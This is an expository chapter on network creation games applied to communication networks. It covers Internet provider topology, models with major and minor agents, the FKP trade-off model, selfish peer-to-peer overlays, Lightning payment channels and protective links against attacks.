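Communication networks fit the assumptions of network creation games better than friendship networks do, because their members are firms or machines that pay for links and benefit from short paths. But these members also sign contracts, charge one another for traffic and limit who may use a link, which the classical games leave out.

### The Internet between providers

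The Internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run separately by access providers, universities, content companies and others. Two networks are linked if they have agreed to exchange traffic. *Fingerprint for Network Topologies* (2008) describes a map from 2006 with 23,480 networks and 49,077 links, or 4.2 links per network. The most common number of links was one. That map was built from the messages in which networks announce their routes to each other. A smaller map, made by tracing the paths of test packets, had 6.3 links per network, so the figures depend on the method.

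Degrees in the Internet are very unequal. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) reports that they follow a power law with an exponent of about −2.2. *Degree Distribution of Competition-Induced Preferential Attachment Graphs* notes, however, that such laws hold only over a limited range of degrees. The map of 23,748 networks that Gulyás and colleagues compared with their navigation game has a diameter of 10 and a clustering coefficient of 0.61. A random network with as many links would have a clustering coefficient of about 0.0002. All these maps date from the 2000s, and the Internet has grown much larger since.

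Two theorems limit the link prices α at which this network could be an equilibrium of the unilateral sum game. Triangles are impossible in equilibrium when α is above (n − 1)/2, so α would have to be at most about 11,900. The diameter must also be below 5 + 2α²/n, so a diameter of 10 requires α to be at least 244. Any price in this wide range is consistent with both theorems, so the test is weak, and passing it doesn't show that an equilibrium with the Internet's links exists.

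The contracts are a more serious problem for the theory. A small network usually pays a larger one for transit (access to the rest of the Internet), and the bill depends on traffic. Networks of similar size often peer, which means they exchange their own customers' traffic for free. So links have no uniform price, and often one end of a link pays the other.

Some links are also closed to some traffic. Suppose a university buys transit from two providers. The map then contains a path between the providers through the university, but the university doesn't offer that route because it would have to pay both providers to carry the traffic. Real routes can therefore be longer than the shortest paths on the map.

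### Major and minor networks

Meirom, Mannor and Orda (2013), in *Network Formation Games with Heterogeneous Players and the Internet Structure*, adapt the bilateral game to these conditions. Their agents are either major, like the largest providers, or minor, like local ones. Each agent wants to be close to all the others, but distance to a major agent counts A times as much as distance to a minor one, where A is above 1. Both agents must agree to a link, and each pays its own cost, which may be lower for major agents.

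If a link costs a major agent less than A, all major agents link to one another. Two major agents without a link would be at least 2 steps apart, so each would save at least A by adding one.

The minor agents can be arranged in more ways that are stable. They can all link to the same major agent, but they can also form lines. For example, suppose a link costs each end 8 and A is 10. Five minor agents in a row are then stable if the two end agents link to different major agents. The middle agent would gain a lot from a link to a major agent, but the major agent refuses. The link would cost it 8 and save it at most 5, because it shortens only a few distances to minor agents. The price of anarchy grows in proportion to the minor agents' link cost.

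Payments between agents remove much of this inefficiency. Suppose now that a link costs each end 5, and a minor agent is 2 steps from some major agent. A direct link would save the minor agent 10 and the major agent only 1. Without payments the major agent refuses, but if the minor agent pays it between 4 and 5, both gain. Meirom and colleagues prove that with payments, and with many agents of both types, the price of anarchy is at most 3/2. In the long networks of the classical bilateral game, the badly placed agents could not make such an offer.

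Links between major agents need no payment, because both ends gain enough without one. The model thus predicts free exchange among the largest networks and payments from small networks to large ones. The Internet works this way, and a uniform link price cannot explain the pattern. But the pattern was well known before the model existed, so it is a fairly weak test of the model.

Meirom and colleagues also let agents join one after another and revise their links in turn. If each agent can break off its links while it renegotiates, the process reaches one of only a few networks, all with nearly the lowest possible total cost when minor agents far outnumber major ones. A minor agent can in effect become a major one. At a link cost of 8, any major agent not yet linked to a minor hub with eight followers gains by linking to it, since the link brings nine agents one step closer. As more major agents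 link to the hub, it attracts more followers. Payments sometimes make the outcome worse, because a hub can pay major agents to link to it and so keep followers who would be better placed elsewhere.

### How well does the two-type game fit?

Meirom and colleagues compared their predictions with maps of the Internet from January 2006 to October 2008. Among the 100 highest-ranked networks, 23% of the possible links existed, against about 2.4% in a random connected set of 100. The highest-ranked networks are therefore densely linked, but far from the complete network the theory predicts. With 77% of the links missing, the average distance among them must have been at least 1.77, whereas the model predicts 1. Part of the gap may come from the maps, which were based on route announcements and so miss many peering links.

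For the minor networks, they removed the densely connected core and all links to it. This left 16,442 networks, about 75% of the total, mostly in short lines and stars. Deleting 0.02% of the remaining links would have removed every cycle. This is weaker support than it looks, because the method favours this result. A small network with two providers in the core lies on a cycle in the full map, and removing its links to the core breaks that cycle.

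The most interesting test is of change over time. In the game, the bound on a minor agent's distance to the major agents falls as the number of major agents grows. The networks ranked 101 to 2,100 were on average about 1.26 steps from the top 100 at the start, and this distance fell by roughly 0.003 steps a month, or about 0.09 over the whole period. Meirom and colleagues argue that under preferential attachment the distance would rise. The 2,000 secondary networks together had 1.9 times as many links as the top 100, so most newcomers would attach to them and end up at least 2 steps from the top 100. But most newcomers are small and would not soon enter the top 2,100, so they would not soon affect this average. The fall in distance fits the game, but it is only weak evidence against preferential attachment.

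### Newcomers who choose once

An earlier model explains the Internet's hubs without any equilibrium. Fabrikant, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2002), in *Heuristically Optimized Trade-offs*, let agents arrive one at a time at random points in a square with sides of length 1. Each newcomer buys a single link and never changes it. It links to the earlier agent for which this sum is lowest:

w × (straight-line distance to that agent) + (that agent's number of steps from the first agent).

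The first term stands for the cost of laying a cable and the second for delay. The weight w determines what the network looks like.

| Weight w, with n agents | Resulting network |
|---|---|
| below 1/√2, or about 0.71 | a star around the first agent |
| from a constant up to well below √n | a few large hubs, and a power law according to the 2002 paper |
| of the order of √n or more | no large hubs, and the share of agents with k links falls exponentially |

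When w is below 1/√2, the network is a star. No two points in the square are more than √2 apart, so linking to the first agent costs less than 1 in total, while linking to any other agent costs at least 1 because that agent is at least 1 step from the first. When w is around √n, a newcomer will accept a longer link to save one step only if the extra length is no more than about the gap between neighbouring agents. Newcomers therefore link to somebody close by, and nobody collects many links.

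In the range between these extremes, the degrees as a whole are very far from a power law, as Berger, Bollobas and colleagues proved in *Degree Distribution of the FKP Network Model*. For almost all ways in which w can grow with n, either the degrees fall off exponentially or all but a vanishing share of the agents have exactly one link. This range made the model famous because it seemed to produce a power law from a trade-off alone, but the 2002 proof gave a lower bound for only part of the distribution.

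So many agents have one link because an agent that links to a nearby agent never receives a link itself. Suppose an agent j linked to an agent p less than 1/w away. Any later newcomer is less than 1/w farther from p than from j, so choosing p adds less than 1 to the first term of its sum. It also lowers the second term by 1, because p is one step closer to the first agent. Every newcomer therefore prefers p to j, and j never receives a link. When w is well below √n, the distance 1/w is much larger than the gaps between agents, so nearly every newcomer links to an agent less than 1/w away.

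The power law also fails among the hubs. Berger and colleagues show that many hubs have almost the maximum number of links, whereas under a power law the largest hubs would differ greatly in degree. *An integrated model of traffic, geography and economy in the Internet* (2008) compares the trade-off model and preferential attachment with the Internet in 2006. The trade-off model's degree distribution is flatter than the Internet's, and preferential attachment's is steeper. The paper measures an error of 11% for the trade-off model, 4% for preferential attachment and about 1% for its own model, which combines traffic, geography and money.

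The trade-off model has a more basic limitation. Since each newcomer buys one link, the network is a tree with just under two links per agent and no triangles, while the Internet has more than four links per constituent network and many triangles. The model does capture the conflict between reducing cable length and reducing delay. *Degree Distribution of Competition-Induced Preferential Attachment Graphs* builds on this idea and shows that competition between two aims can produce preferential attachment. The resulting degree distribution is a genuine power law with an upper limit on degree, which is more realistic than one without a limit.

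### Peers that choose their neighbours

In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers pass messages directly to one another. Each keeps a list of others it contacts, and these contacts form an overlay, a network that runs on top of the Internet. Adding a contact requires only memory and upkeep, not a cable or a contract, so it is fairly realistic to assume that one agent creates a link using a fixed amount of resources.

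In 2004, Chun, Fonseca and colleagues simulated such peers in *Characterizing Selfishly Constructed Overlay Routing Networks*. With 20 peers, each peer could examine every possible set of links. The researchers tried three rules for what a link costs its buyer.

| Cost of a link | Typical equilibrium networks |
|---|---|
| The same for every link | stars at prices from 2 to about 15, then trees in which most peers have one link |
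| Random, depending on whom the buyer links to | a core of the cheapest peers, to which everyone else links |
| Proportional to the other peer's number of links | no stars, similar degrees, longer distances and no triangles at prices of 1 or more |

The equilibrium depends strongly on the cost rule. Under the third rule, at a price of 2, many of the networks gave every peer exactly three links. The star with a paying centre is stable in the similar game of Chauhan and colleagues, but these simulations started from random networks and never reached a star.

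Simulations of larger groups with the uniform price also tend to produce networks with a few centres. In *Selfish vs. Unselfish Optimization of Network Creation*, Schneider and Kirkpatrick used 100 agents who bought, dropped or moved one link at a time. At a price of 20, the agents often formed a star. At 10, they often formed a network with three centres, in which everyone else was linked to two of the three. This network had 196 links, and no two agents were more than 2 steps apart. Schneider and Kirkpatrick state that this model "will never generate the power law tails" of the Internet. This is a reasonable description of the simulations, but it is too strong for equilibria in general, since at prices of 2n or more the unilateral sum game has tree equilibria whose hubs follow a power law.

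Chun and colleagues also placed 100 peers on a simulated Internet and measured distances as delays in milliseconds. These peers tested one random new contact at a time, much as real overlay software does, so the final networks need not be Nash equilibria. Without a limit on links, a few peers had very many and most others relied on them. With a limit of ten links per peer, central peers appeared only when links were very expensive. The limit made delays longer, but it also made the network more resistant to attacks on its best-connected members. Depending on the link cost, the tail of the degree distribution ranged from exponential to roughly a power law, though 100 peers are too few to distinguish a power law from its alternatives.

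### Peers that never settle

All this assumes that the peers reach a stable network. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *On the Topologies Formed by Selfish Peers*, prove that sometimes no stable network exists. Their peers have fixed positions, and the straight-line distance between two peers represents the delay of a direct connection. A peer's stretch to another peer is the length of its route there divided by the straight-line distance. Each peer tries to minimize α times its number of links plus the sum of its stretches to all other peers. Only the peer that stores a contact can use the link.

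Five peers and a link price of 0.6 are enough. P and Q are about 1 apart. X, Y and Z form a row about 2 away from them, with neighbours about 1 apart. P and Q link to each other, as do X and Y, and Y and Z. P also links to X, and Q links to Y.

- P adds a link to Y. This costs 0.6 and lowers its total stretch by about 0.9.
- Q's route to Y through P is now slightly shorter than a route through Z would be, so Q gains slightly by moving its own link from Y to Z.
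- P can now reach Z through Q, and Y through X. It drops its link to Y, which saves 0.6 and adds only 0.55 to its stretch.
- Q has lost its good route to Y through P, so it moves its link back from Z to Y.

The network is now the same as at the start. Moscibroda and colleagues show that no other choice of links is stable either, and that similar examples exist however large the link price is. Agents can also cycle in the social network creation game, but here there is no equilibrium for them to reach. Deciding whether a given set of peers has an equilibrium is NP-hard. In practice, peers also join and leave constantly, but the example shows that links can keep changing even when the set of peers is fixed.

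When equilibria exist, they can be very inefficient. No stretch in an equilibrium can exceed α + 1, since a peer could add a direct link at cost α and lower the stretch to 1. The price of anarchy is therefore at most of the order of α or n, whichever is smaller. Moscibroda and colleagues show that an equilibrium with peers on a line can reach this order. The gaps between peers grow exponentially from left to right, and many peers' routes to the right must first go left. If each peer had linked to its nearest neighbour on both sides, every stretch would have been 1.

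An overlay of selfish peers can be stable, depending on which nodes the peers want to reach and whether others can refuse their links. *Stability of P2P Networks Under Greedy Peering (Full Version)* (2024) studies a blockchain network whose peers want to be close on average to the miners, the computers that add new blocks of transactions. If peers can accept any number of incoming links, a stable network always exists. With a cap on incoming links, the paper proves this only for peers with one outgoing link each and for certain network sizes.

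### Payment channels

Payment channel networks such as Lightning, which carries payments in Bitcoin, combine several motives from these games. Recording every payment on the blockchain is slow and costs a fee. Two users can instead open a channel by locking up a deposit once, then pay each other by changing how they divide it. Users without a common channel can pay each other through intermediaries, who charge a fee.

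Opening a channel is therefore a strategic choice of link. The user pays a blockchain fee and ties up money. In return, the user pays fewer intermediaries, which is similar to the benefit of being close to others in some games. The user may also earn fees as an intermediary, as in the game of Samoylenko and colleagues.

Suppose 100 users form a star, in which one user, the centre, has opened channels to all the others. Each user makes one payment a month to every other user, intermediaries charge 1 cent per payment, and a channel costs whoever opens it 60 cents a month. The centre earns 9,702 cents a month in fees and spends 5,940 on channels. Another user could copy it by opening the 98 missing channels for 5,880 cents. This would save 98 cents on the user's own payments and, if the two centres share the traffic equally, earn 4,753 cents in fees. The user would lose money, as it would by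 opening fewer channels, so the star is an equilibrium. If channels cost less than 49.5 cents a month, copying the centre would be profitable.

A long line of users is less stable. If the user at the end pays for its own channel, it can move that channel one place towards the middle at no extra cost and pay fewer intermediaries.

The star depends on the fixed fee, however, and intermediaries in Lightning set their own fees. A rival that charged 0.9 cents would attract all the payments it could carry and earn about 8,555 cents, which is more than its channels cost. Competition over fees can therefore break up a star that is stable in the simpler game, and Lightning does have many hubs instead of a single centre.

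Deposits break another assumption of the classical games, that a link works in both directions without limit. A channel can carry a payment only if the sender's side holds enough money, and each payment moves money to the other side, so the shortest path may be unusable at times. Outsiders cannot check this, because they can see the size of a public channel's deposit but not how its owners currently divide it, and users can also keep channels off the public map. It is therefore hard to test whether users' choices are in equilibrium, even though opening a channel is a clear and costly decision.

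### Extra links as protection

Operators also buy links they don't need for short paths, so that a failure or an attack cannot cut them off. Doubez and colleagues analyse a game in which agents can buy both links and protection. An attacker infects one unprotected agent, the infection spreads to all unprotected agents connected to it, and the infected agents drop out. Each survivor values the number of other survivors it can reach, at any distance.

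Without an attacker, equilibria of this game are trees or have no links at all. With an attacker, equilibria may contain cycles but have at most 2n − 4 links, less than twice as many as a tree. Doubez and colleagues prove that when at least some agents buy protection and links, the total payoff after an attack is close to n², about as high as without an attacker. This holds for attackers who strike at random, infect as many agents as possible or try to minimise the total payoff. But a specially designed attacker can make agents build networks that are hardly better than having no links.

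A fear of attack could thus explain some of the Internet's spare links, which a game about distance alone could explain only by a low link price. But fear of attack gives agents no reason to keep paths short. The game's limit of fewer than 2n links is tight, and the Internet map of 2006 slightly exceeded it, with about 2.09 links per network.
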